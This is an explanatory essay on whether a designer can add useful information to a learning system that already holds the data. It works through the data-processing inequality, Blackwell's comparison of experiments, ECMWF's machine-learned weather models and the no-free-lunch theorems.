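# Can a designer give a learner useful information it does not already have?

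## The question, the intuition behind it and the basic terms

Machine-learning systems use data they have seen to predict data they have not. Before any data arrives, people choose which patterns a system can represent, which of them it favours, what records it trains on and what counts as a good prediction. How much those choices can add to the data is a question in statistics and information theory, and philosophers asked it long before. For example, suppose an engineer builds a weather-forecasting system that will read every instrument she can read, and gives it the same archives she studied. Can she tell it anything useful that it does not already have?

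The forecaster is a *learner*, a system that predicts unseen data from the data it has received and its built-in assumptions. *Unseen data* are the outcomes it must predict but has not observed, such as tomorrow's rain in Lyon. The engineer is the *designer*, whoever or whatever (it could be another program) sets the learner's built-in assumptions, algorithm, training data or goal. The learner's *vantage point* is everything it predicts from, namely its data and built-in assumptions.

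Something close to the engineer's forecaster already runs. Conventional forecasting begins with an "analysis", an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere that blends observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. Making one takes a lot of human knowledge. As the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explained in its newsletter, people have to know how uncertain the observations and the earlier forecast are, and they have to convert the radiation a satellite measures into the quantities the model uses. ECMWF's AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) project drops the analysis and learns from observations alone. In *From observations to forecasts* (2026), ECMWF described a prototype that starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of observations, within minutes of their arrival. The prototype still uses data from only a limited subset of the available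 instruments, so "every instrument" remains an idealisation.

In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP, a model from the same project that forecasts without physics equations, with ECMWF's physics-based system over June 2022. GraphDOP did better near the ground. Its error for air temperature at two metres started at 1.8 kelvin, against 2.4 for the physics-based system, and its advantage lasted until day four. For wind at ten metres, the advantage lasted to day ten. Higher up, outside the tropics, the two were about level for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physics-based system did better. The equations people wrote down may improve forecasts higher up and worsen them near the surface, but one summer month is a small test, and the two systems also use different observations.

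### The intuition that nothing is left to add

The argument for answering no is that a system cannot know anything about the unseen that its inputs do not carry. If the forecaster already has all the readings, anything the engineer works out from them was already in them. The blogger kronosapiens describes a chain from the world to measurements to an analysis, in which the analysis may be easier to use than the measurements but cannot contain more information about the world. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise.

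Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* illustrates the intuition with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who lets fast gas molecules through a gate one way and slow ones the other, making one side of a box hot and the other cold. Inspecting the molecules normally cancels out what the demon gains by sorting them. A demon that already knew where all the molecules were could sort them for a net gain. In Yudkowsky's toy version, some water can be in any of four states, the demon's memory can be in any of four states, and the two always match. The demon can use the match to push the water into a single known state, which makes the water colder. After that, the memory no longer has any connection with the water.

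Knowledge of the molecules is therefore a physical resource, and a memory cannot come to match a thing without interacting with it. If it could, beliefs formed without observing the molecules would be enough to run a refrigerator. Yudkowsky concludes that "to form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it."

This argument limits what the engineer can contribute less than it seems to. Yudkowsky explicitly excludes logical truths and restricts the argument to "logically omniscient" minds, which have already drawn every consequence of what they know, as no forecaster has. The argument also requires only that observation happen somewhere, not that the learner do the observing. An engineer who has watched forty winters can write what she learned into the program, and the program's match with the weather then comes from her observations.

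An older form of the question is the problem of induction. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, such as concluding that the next slice of bread will nourish us because past bread has. The inference seems to need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Leah Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the premise, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume concluded that we make the inference out of custom rather than reason. Philosophers have since tried to get round the dilemma with probability theory. On one reading that Henderson discusses, the attempt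 shows that the missing premise lies in the probabilities a reasoner starts with, which for a learner means its built-in assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning later made a related point in mathematical form.

### Measuring what a learner lacks

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a learner assigns before it sees any data. *Bayesian updating* multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results so they add up to one. For example, suppose a learner draws a coin at random from a drawer that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. The prior is one half for each. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to two thirds, and the probability of heads on the next toss is five sixths.

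The prior goes on mattering after the data come in. Rudolf Carnap studied a family of prediction rules, which Henderson sets out, and for a coin they give the probability of heads on the next toss as

(heads so far + k) / (tosses so far + 2k),

where k is a positive number fixed in advance. Suppose nine of ten tosses have landed heads. With k = 1, which is Laplace's "rule of succession", the forecast for heads is 83 percent. With k = 100 it is 52 percent. Both learners have seen the same ten tosses, and nothing in those tosses settles which value of k was the right one to start with.

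*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 98 percent of the time has 0.14 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. If a friend watches a fair coin and reports the result correctly nine times in ten, the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss.

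*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Suppose another friend only repeats what the first one said. The repetition gives 0.53 bits to someone who did not hear the original and nothing to someone who did. Conditioning on what a person already knows can also increase the information. If you toss two fair coins, the result of one gives no information about the other, but it gives a full bit to someone who already knows that both landed the same way up.

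The engineer needs to measure conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is the information her advice Y adds about tomorrow's weather X when the forecaster already holds the data Z. Advice that would be very useful to a stranger may be useless to the forecaster because the forecaster already has that information. Conversely, a note that a barometer reads three hectopascals too high gives no information about tomorrow's weather by itself, but it may be quite useful to a learner that has the barometer's readings.

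*Log loss* is the penalty for a forecast, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the coin example from *Deep Learning Interviews* (2022), heads has a probability of 98 percent. A forecaster who gives that figure has a log loss of 0.03 bits when the coin lands heads and 5.64 bits when it lands tails.

*KL divergence* (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution, Q, when another, P, is true:

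D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The order of P and Q matters. If a coin is fair and the forecast is 98 percent heads, the extra loss is 1.84 bits per toss. If the coin lands heads 98 percent of the time and the forecast is 50 percent, the extra loss is only 0.86 bits, so unfounded confidence adds more loss than unfounded doubt in this example.

These quantities fit together in a simple identity, which David Wolpert includes in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019):

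expected log loss = entropy + KL divergence.

Conditional on the data the forecaster holds, its expected loss is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence. The entropy is the loss that nobody with only those data could avoid, however good their assumptions. The KL divergence is the additional loss caused by errors in the forecaster's probabilities.

### Three things a designer might supply

The designer could give the learner a fact about the world, a correction to its assumptions, or the result of a computation. Whether she can add anything depends on which of these she tries to give.

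A fact is something the designer has observed and the learner has not. For example, she sees fog outside her window that no station has reported. If the learner uses the fact properly, it lowers the entropy part of the expected loss by exactly the conditional mutual information between the fact and the unseen weather, given what the learner already has. In the case as described, the forecaster reads everything she reads, so that amount is zero and the intuition is correct, but she can help if she has one relevant observation that the forecaster lacks.

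Correcting a learner's assumptions can reduce the excess without new measurements. An early version of AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned forecasting model, was trained on decades of weather records but often forecast negative rainfall. It also produced too much drizzle, and in places it forecast more convective rain than total rain, which is impossible because convective rain is part of the total. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a new final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and makes convective rain a fraction, between zero and one, of the total. Precipitation forecasts improved substantially. Forecasters had long clipped negative values to zero after the fact, but Moldovan and colleagues argue that applying the limit during training helps more, because the network can then use the whole negative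 range to represent "no rain". The same update also changed the training schedule and added years of data, so the new layer may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the engineers built in a fact they already knew, that rainfall cannot be negative, which the network's earlier assumptions had not ruled out.

A correction can help only a learner whose assumptions are wrong, and such a learner's own probabilities are a poor guide to whether it is improving. Mutual information is never negative, yet the psychologist Todd Gureckis was puzzled to find negative "information gain" in his own work. In Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021), he credits a colleague, Fred Callaway, with simulations in which it arises from an incorrect prior. For example, a learner tossing a fair coin might start out 99 percent sure that the coin lands heads 98 percent of the time, and 1 percent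 sure that it is fair. The learner's uncertainty about the next toss, computed from its own probabilities, is 0.17 bits at first and close to one bit after enough tosses. By that measure it has lost information, even though its predictions have improved, with its expected log loss falling from 2.7 bits a toss to about 1.

The result of a computation is something the learner's data and assumptions already imply but the learner has not worked out. Suppose a computer produces "coin tosses" from a published formula and starting number, and a learner has both. Strictly, the next toss has no entropy for this learner, because the formula and starting number determine it. But until the learner runs the formula, it can do no better than predict 50 percent, which gives it a loss of one bit per toss. A designer who runs the formula and passes on the result removes that loss, while adding no information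 by Shannon's measure. Yudkowsky set this case aside. Such help can be very useful to real learners because they all have limited computation, though a learner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from it.

One piece of help can mix these kinds. With enough computation, a machine can try every key to an encrypted message. Lydia Nottingham argues in a blog post on the data-processing inequality that this search produces many strings of gibberish along with the plain text, and that nobody can tell which string is the message without some outside knowledge of the language. A designer who gives the learner a program that picks out the right string therefore gives it some of that knowledge as well as computation.

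## How the data-processing inequality limits what a designer can add

The data-processing inequality applies to three variables in a chain. Something in the world, X, influences a measurement, Y, and somebody then works out Z from Y without looking at X again. The working may involve chance (a coin flip, say, or a bad phone line), as long as the chance part has no connection with X beyond what Y already shows. In symbols, the joint probability splits up as

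p(x, y, z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y),

and the usual shorthand is X → Y → Z. An equivalent condition is I(X;Z|Y) = 0, which means that Z offers nothing about X to someone who already has Y. For any such chain,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses the *chain rule* for information: what two variables together reveal about X equals what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds for someone who already has the first. You can count Y and Z in either order:

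I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Because X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Therefore I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), and since conditional mutual information is never negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). In *Lecture 4* of a course on information theory, Xie summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

The proof also shows that the processing loses I(X;Y|Z). In the earlier example, a friend reports a coin toss correctly nine times in ten, and the report carries 0.53 bits. If a second friend hears the report and passes it on, again correctly nine times in ten, the second-hand report matches the coin 82 percent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. The missing 0.21 bits are what you would gain, on average, by also asking the friend who saw the toss.

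The inequality limits only information about X. Noël (2026), in *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, gives the example of a channel that flips a coin and sends the result along with the message. The receiver ends up with more information than the sender had, but all of the extra information is about the coin. Noise can also destroy a message. In another of Noël's channels, the message is one of three numbers, and a coin flip decides whether it arrives unchanged or shifts to the next number, with the last wrapping around to the first. If the three messages are equally likely, one pass leaves 0.58 of the original 1.58 bits. After 25 passes, each output has a probability within a ten-millionth of one third, whatever the sender chose, and nothing the receiver does afterwards can recover the message.

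Processing loses nothing about X when I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Statisticians then call Z a *sufficient statistic*. For independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. If seven of ten tosses landed heads, the 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order doesn't help estimate it. Carnap's prediction rules use only the number of heads and the number of tosses, and for a coin like this they lose no information by ignoring the order. A good summary can be much shorter than the data and much easier to use, and it can carry as much information about X, but not more.

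### The bound for a learner that already has data

For the engineer and her forecaster, the chain has to take account of what the forecaster already has. Let U be the unseen data, D the learner's data, E the designer's evidence and M the design, meaning whatever she builds in. E covers everything she has observed that might bear on U, including her training and all the winters she has lived through. She makes M from E and D, with any random choices she likes. Someone who had both E and D would therefore learn nothing more about U from M:

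I(U;M|D,E) = 0.

(This fails if the design itself affects the outcome, as when a traffic forecast changes which roads people take.)

The rest is the same argument as before, now for someone who holds D throughout. Count E and M in both orders:

I(U;E,M|D) = I(U;E|D) + I(U;M|D,E)

I(U;E,M|D) = I(U;M|D) + I(U;E|D,M).

Since I(U;M|D,E) is zero,

I(U;M|D) = I(U;E|D) − I(U;E|D,M) ≤ I(U;E|D).

The design can give the learner no more information than the evidence would have. The difference, I(U;E|D,M), is the information the learner would still gain from seeing the evidence after it has the design. An appendix to *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) derives the same inequality by adding D to every variable in the chain, which gives UD → ED → MD, and then applying the ordinary data-processing inequality.

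If the designer's evidence provides no information about U beyond what D provides, the right-hand side is zero and the design adds no information about U. An engineer who gives her forecaster every reading she has is in this position. Even if she generated a million designs at random and kept the one that best fits the archives, her choice would depend only on D and some coin flips, so it would give a learner that has D no new information about tomorrow.

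As in the fog example, these bits measure savings in log loss. A design worth 0.3 bits can lower the learner's expected log loss by 0.3 bits if the learner forecasts with the correct probabilities before and after the design.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives an argument for using log loss here. It measures the benefit of extra information by how far the information lowers the best achievable expected loss, for any loss function, and imposes one requirement. Merging outcomes that differ only in something unrelated to the information must not make the information more valuable. For example, suppose the outcomes are "dry", "rain, and a coin lands heads" and "rain, and the coin lands tails". Information about the weather shouldn't become more valuable when the two rainy outcomes are merged, since the coin has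 nothing to do with the weather. With three or more possible outcomes, the only measure that always meets this requirement is mutual information, up to a choice of units, or conditional mutual information if the user already has some data. With only two outcomes, the requirement is weaker and other measures also meet it, including the reduction in the rate of wrong guesses.

### A limit from the length of the design

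There is another cap, which doesn't depend on what the designer knows. If the design is a file of L bits, it has at most 2^L possible versions, so its entropy is at most L, and

I(U;M|D) ≤ H(M|D) ≤ L.

Suppose the engineer trains a thousand versions of her forecaster on the archives, tests them on last winter's records, and keeps the best one. If the forecaster is never given those records, they are evidence only she has, and they may contain a lot of information about future weather. But her choice among a thousand versions conveys at most ten bits of it. If the forecaster is given the records too, her choice adds no information.

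U can stand for a single outcome or for everything the learner will ever have to predict, and in the second case the cap applies to the total. In the example of the drawer with one fair coin and one two-headed coin, the learner draws a coin and predicts its tosses. The designer has seen which coin it is and can tell the learner in one bit. Her message lowers the expected log loss by 0.31 bits on the first toss, by 0.55 bits over the first two, and by 0.99 bits over the first ten. The total never passes one bit, however many tosses there are, because the learner would soon have worked out from the tosses which coin it had.

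A small design can therefore add little useful information for a learner with correct probabilities. Most designs are not small, and for a large program the message-length bound is so loose that the designer's evidence limits what the design can add.

### An example with two sensors

To see how much a designer can add, suppose U is a fair bit, such as whether a valve is open. The learner's sensor for U, D, is wrong 20 percent of the time. The designer's sensor, E, is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the two sensors' errors are independent.

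With D alone, the learner is 80 percent sure of the answer, and its remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. If it also has E, the two readings agree 74 percent of the time. It is then 97 percent sure, with 0.18 bits of uncertainty. The other 26 percent of the time they disagree. The better sensor is right in 69 percent of those cases, and the uncertainty is 0.89 bits, which is higher than before the learner saw E. The average is

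0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89 ≈ 0.36 bits,

so the designer's evidence lowers the uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.36 bits. The most she can add is therefore about 0.36 bits. To a stranger with no sensor at all, the same reading would be worth 0.53 bits. The learner gets less out of it because D has already told it part of what E shows.

She can reach that maximum by passing on the reading. If she sends it through a noisy line that flips one bit in ten, the learner gains only 0.21 bits. Combining both sensors' readings into a best guess and sending that doesn't help either. Her sensor is more reliable, so her best guess always equals E, and the learner must still weigh it against D. A learner that ignored D and relied on her guess would always be 90 percent sure, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty instead of the 0.36 it could have had.

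Suppose instead that the designer has no sensor on the valve and reads the learner's display through a dirty window, getting it wrong 10 percent of the time. Her reading still matches the valve 74 percent of the time and would give 0.17 bits of information about it to someone with no other evidence. But her reading depends on the valve only through the display (U → D → E), which the learner already has. I(U;E|D) is therefore zero, and she can give the learner no further information about the valve.

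Forecasters face a similar overlap between old and recent records. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the example of a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern. The current month's value gives about 0.2 bits about next month's, and the full history gives about 0.94. A designer who has the full history could thus add up to 0.74 bits to a learner that sees only the current month. In a simpler series, where each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise, the latest value contains all the information the past has about the future, so older records would add nothing. Both examples assume that the learner knows the rule that produces the series. If it doesn't, older records are worth more because they also help it work out the rule.

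### Why the bound has to be conditional

Any limit on what the designer can add has to account for the learner's own data, D. The ordinary inequality leaves D out: if the designer makes M from E alone, then I(U;M) ≤ I(U;E). This bounds how much someone who has only the design can learn about U. For a learner that also has D, the bound can be too high or too low.

The dirty window shows that it can be too generous, but it can also be far too strict. Suppose the learner holds D and the designer holds E, two independent fair coin flips written as 0 or 1. Let U = D XOR E, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone gives any information about U, since U is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever way that flip came out. Yet a learner that holds D and then receives E knows U for certain, so I(U;E) = 0 while I(U;E|D) = 1.

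In a secret code, for example, a message scrambled with a random key looks like noise, and so does the key, but anyone with both can read the message. A designer who checked only whether the key predicts anything on its own would conclude that it is useless and leave it out of the design.

| Designer's evidence | Value to a stranger (bits) | Value to a learner that has D (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor with 10 percent error | 0.53 | 0.36 |
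| The learner's own display, misread 10 percent of the time | 0.17 | 0 |
| The other half of an XOR | 0 | 1 |

The XOR case is extreme, but milder cases are common. Xie points out that along a chain, learning the last variable cannot strengthen the connection between the other two, and then gives an example outside a chain where it does. The example adds the results of two fair coin tosses, each written as 0 or 1. The tosses are independent, so one alone gives no information about the other. For someone who knows the sum, however, seeing one toss gives half a bit of information about the other on average. A sum of 0 or 2 already determines both tosses. A sum of 1, which comes up half the time, leaves one bit of uncertainty, and seeing either toss removes it. The note about the barometer that reads three hectopascals too high is another case of this kind.

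### From forecasts to decisions

Log loss suits a learner that reports probabilities, but most people who use a forecast have to decide something, such as whether to cancel a ferry. In the vocabulary of the statistician David Blackwell, an *experiment* specifies how likely each observation is in each possible state of the world. To *garble* an experiment is to pass its observations through noise that does not depend on the state, as the friend who passes on a report of a coin toss does. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved that if B is a garbling of A, then a decision maker can achieve with A any expected losses she can achieve with B, whatever the decision. She can add the noise to A's observations herself and then act as she would have acted on B.

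The converse, that B must be a garbling of A if A is at least as good for every possible decision, is harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for a world with two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. The inequality for bits is one case of this general ordering. In *On Experiments*, van Rooyen (2025) derives mutual information as the fall in the lowest achievable expected log loss.

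Blackwell's theorem guarantees that better evidence never hurts an optimal decision maker, but not that it helps with the decision at hand. In the valve example, suppose the learner only has to guess open or shut. With D alone it is wrong 20 percent of the time, and adding the designer's sensor, which errs 10 percent of the time, halves that. If her sensor errs 25 percent of the time instead, it still gives the learner 0.12 bits of information, because the learner becomes more confident when the readings agree and less confident when they don't. This change in confidence helps if the learner must give probabilities. But if it only has to guess, its best guess is always whatever D says, so it is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

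Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked in Blackwell's sense, because each is better for some decisions. Even when one experiment ranks above another, that ranking can fail once the user has other data. Blackwell showed in 1951 that the ranking still holds if the additional data are independent of both experiments, given the state of the world. In the XOR example, which lacks this independence, the 10 percent sensor is more useful to a stranger than the other half of the XOR, which is worthless to them, but a learner that holds D would much rather have the other half. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows that one signal is more valuable than another, whatever else the user has and whatever the user wants, exactly when every possible reading of the better signal either reveals the state or determines the other signal's reading. This condition is very demanding,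 so a designer can seldom rank her evidence without knowing what the learner already has.

Exact copies are also rare, but the bound extends to near-copies through *deficiency*, an idea from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Deficiency measures how far one experiment is from being a garbling of another, and van Rooyen shows how to compute it by linear programming. If the learner can simulate the designer's evidence from its own data with only a small error, that evidence can lower the learner's expected loss by at most the error times the largest possible loss.

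All this assumes that the decision maker may use any rule, but a lender, for example, may have to treat two groups alike. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves that garbling still never helps if the restriction applies to the whole process from the state of the world to the action. The lender can get any permitted result of using the noisy report from the clean one by adding the noise herself, and it is still permitted because the result is the same.

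Such restrictions can change how useful evidence is. In van Rooyen's example, a lender must predict who will repay. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one credit report is wrong for 10 percent of applicants in each of two groups, while another is never wrong for one group and wrong for 20 percent of the other. The groups are the same size, half of each will repay, and the lender sees only the report, not the group. With no restriction, both reports lead to 10 percent errors. If the lender must also satisfy "equalized odds", people who would repay must be equally likely to get a loan in either group, and so must people who would not. The first report still leads to 10 percent errors. The second becomes useless, because any rule that responds to it violates the requirement, and the lender can do no better than tossing a coin. A designer who compared only the overall error rates would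 think the reports equally good.

Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work. They are harder to include because the proof assumes that the decision maker can do the processing herself, and a learner with limited computation may not be able to.

### Premises that can fail

The bound assumes that the learner forecasts with the same joint distribution over U, D, E and M that is used to calculate the bound. In the valve example, the learner must know that its own sensor errs 20 percent of the time, that the designer's errs 10 percent of the time, that their errors are independent, and which sensor a message comes from. If the learner has the wrong error rate for its own sensor, the designer can improve the learner's forecasts by correcting it, even if the designer has no additional evidence. A short correction can reduce log loss by more than the correction's length in bits.

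The theorems also assume that whoever receives the evidence makes the best possible use of it. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which a signal leaves someone who overreacts to it worse off. A person can take or decline a bet that wins 20 if an event happens and loses 30 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the event's probability is above 60 percent, and the person starts at 50. After a signal, a Bayesian would put the probability at either zero or about 56 percent, and so would decline the bet and lose nothing. A person who overreacts to the favourable signal puts the probability at 62.5 percent and takes the bet. The favourable signal comes eight times in nine, so this person loses about 1.67 on average over both signals, but would have declined the bet and lost nothing without a signal.

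People who underreact are safer, because having some information never leaves them worse off than having none, but more information can leave them worse off than less. Whitmeyer's example uses the same bet and a person who moves only half as far as Bayes' rule requires. A detailed signal would take a Bayesian's belief to 0, 62.5 or 87.5 percent, with equal chances. The underreacting person ends up at 25, 56 or 69 percent, bets only in the last case, and earns 4.58 on average. If a designer merges the two favourable readings into one, that reading would take a Bayesian to 75 percent and takes the underreacting person to 62.5, which is enough to bet. The underreacting person's average then rises to 5, which is what a Bayesian earns from either signal. The designer has made this person better off by removing information.

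Whitmeyer proves that this is the normal situation for imperfect users. Among rules that consistently distort the Bayesian answer, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and that extra detail is always useful for some decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) allows an exception for a family of "divisible" rules, which it describes as essentially Bayesian, but Whitmeyer finds that these fail too. The two results probably differ because Whitmeyer considers every decision problem and the other paper appears to consider only some. In any case, the exception is narrow and would not cover a learner with too little computation to work out what its data imply.

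Finally, the bound compares forecasts made from the same D, with and without the design. A designer who gets the forecaster to read a new ocean buoy has changed D, and the buoy may supply evidence that neither she nor the forecaster had. She also changes D if she decides which records go into the archive, and the learner may then misread those records unless it knows how she chose them.

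## Why a learner needs built-in assumptions, and what a good one is worth

The bound on what a designer can add assumes that the learner already forecasts with the right probabilities. A learner cannot get those probabilities from data alone. It also needs assumptions about how the cases it has seen relate to the cases it has not. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show how little a learner can do without such assumptions.

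### Eight kinds of oatmeal

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, so there are eight kinds. If these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or not.

Suppose a learner has tasted five kinds and must predict the other three. Its five labels leave eight of the 256 labellings, one for each way of labelling the unseen kinds. Whatever the learner guesses, one of the eight makes all three guesses right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Averaged over the eight, the learner is right half the time. A learner that makes the opposite guess for each unseen kind has the same average, and so does one that tosses a coin.

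Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a very short proof of the general case in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every labelling is equally likely, an unseen input is equally likely to have each label, whatever labels the other inputs have. The mutual information between the learner's data and the unseen labels is therefore zero. They point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

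When all labellings are equally likely, the learners are equal only if you score them by how many guesses they get wrong. Under log loss, a learner that assigns each guess a probability of 50 percent loses one bit per unseen label, while one that assigns 90 percent loses 1.74 bits on average. The best forecast is therefore always 50 percent.

A learner needs built-in assumptions whether it uses Bayesian or frequentist statistics. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains, a Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all functions has no bias. A frequentist doesn't use a prior, but introduces a bias by choosing which hypothesis to test next.

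### What an assumption changes

If the learner assumes that taste depends on at most one feature, it has only eight rules to consider: always tasty, never tasty, and tasty exactly when the bowl is hot, cold, bright, dull, smelly or odourless. Any two of these rules disagree about at least four of the eight kinds, so no two of them can fit the same five labels. If one of the eight rules is true, the learner can find it from any five labels and get all three unseen kinds right.

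In machine learning, an *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The one-feature assumption is an inductive bias, and it makes the learner's predictions worse when it is false. Suppose the five labels fit "tasty when hot". Seven other labellings fit them too, and if one of those is the truth, the learner gets 57 percent of the unseen kinds wrong on average, which is worse than tossing a coin. Averaged over all eight labellings, its error rate is still one half.

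A softer version of the assumption is safer. Suppose the learner splits half of its prior probability equally among the eight rules and the other half equally among all 256 labellings. After five labels that fit "tasty when hot", it gives that rule's answer a 90 percent probability for each unseen kind. If the five labels instead fit none of the rules, it goes back to 50 percent.

Over all eight labels, this learner's total log loss is about 4 bits if a one-feature rule is true and 9 bits if not. A learner that gives every labelling the same probability always loses 8 bits. The assumption therefore reduces the loss by about 4 bits when it is right and adds about 1 bit when it is wrong, so a designer should build it in if she thinks it is at least 20 percent likely to be right.

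### What the theorems imply for real learners

Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the theorems do not assume all labellings are equally likely in the real world, a claim hardly anyone believes. The average over labellings is a tool for comparing algorithms before anyone has made an assumption. Saying only that the world is not uniform doesn't give a reason to prefer one algorithm, because all algorithms also do equally well when averaged over all possible priors. Justifying a preference requires specifying a particular non-uniform prior.

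Wolpert's favourite illustration is *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose among algorithms. You train each one on part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep the best. "Anti-cross-validation" runs the same test but keeps the worst. On Wolpert's average, the two do equally well on unseen inputs. Wolpert also shows that under some priors, anti-cross-validation does better than a coin toss and cross-validation does worse.

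Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all labellings as if they were equally likely, because doing so assumes that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to grant that. They also doubt that the universe has any distribution over learning problems. They think Wolpert has to justify his assumption. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no averaging: every procedure that makes predictions from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well.

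Their main argument is that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone. They also take a *model*, which is a prior or a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. For example, *empirical risk minimisation* takes a set of rules and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the data are independent draws from one source, and new cases come from the same source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

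√(ln N / 2n),

where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 1.9 percentage points. A method that picks the rule with the most errors gets equally close to the worst rule in the set. Relative to the model, then, there is a good reason to prefer the first method.

This guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's average. If the labels are random, every rule in a modest set is wrong about half the time, so even the best one is useless and it doesn't matter which method you use.

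The guarantee also doesn't show that the model is good. If the best of the 1,000 rules is wrong 40 percent of the time, the method will find a rule that is wrong about 40 percent of the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. A user can defend a model by pointing to earlier evidence, but drawing conclusions from that evidence took assumptions too, and trying to justify those leads back to Hume's problem of induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that methods that penalise complicated models still need a restrictive model, and that there is no "universal learner".

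Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that a method can deserve credit apart from the model it uses. But both sides agree that somebody has to supply the model, and this leaves a designer plenty to do. (Deep learning fits their account less well, as they admit, because it is hard to say where the method ends and the model begins.)

### Whether a preference for simplicity is enough

Lattimore and Hutter argue that a single assumption, that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, will do for all the problems we care about. If they are right, a designer does not have to find new assumptions for each problem.

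The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million ones, so that string has low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

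Very few strings are simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues note that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings have a complexity at least k bits below their length. For ten bits, that is at most one string in 512. So almost all the labellings in an average over every possible labelling have no pattern to learn.

Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior* turns the preference for simplicity into probabilities. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes it as a Bayesian mixture that includes every computable probability distribution and gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the weight, but no computable hypothesis gets zero weight. To keep the total weight from exceeding one, K is measured using only programs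 in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another.

With this prior there is a free lunch. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if all but a fixed number of inputs have labels, and there are enough inputs, some algorithm has an expected error below one half. They call this result "extremely weak" because it does not show how far below one half the error is. They prove a stronger result for an algorithm that chooses the simplest labelling that fits the data. When the labelled inputs are chosen at random and make up a small share of a large number of inputs, its error rate is at most about 2K divided by the number of labels, where K is the complexity of the true labelling given the inputs.

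For a labelling of 100 bits and 100,000 labels, that comes to 0.2 percent. With 100 labels it comes to 200 percent, which guarantees nothing. The full bound also includes constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each, so a learner may need thousands of labels before the guarantee is useful.

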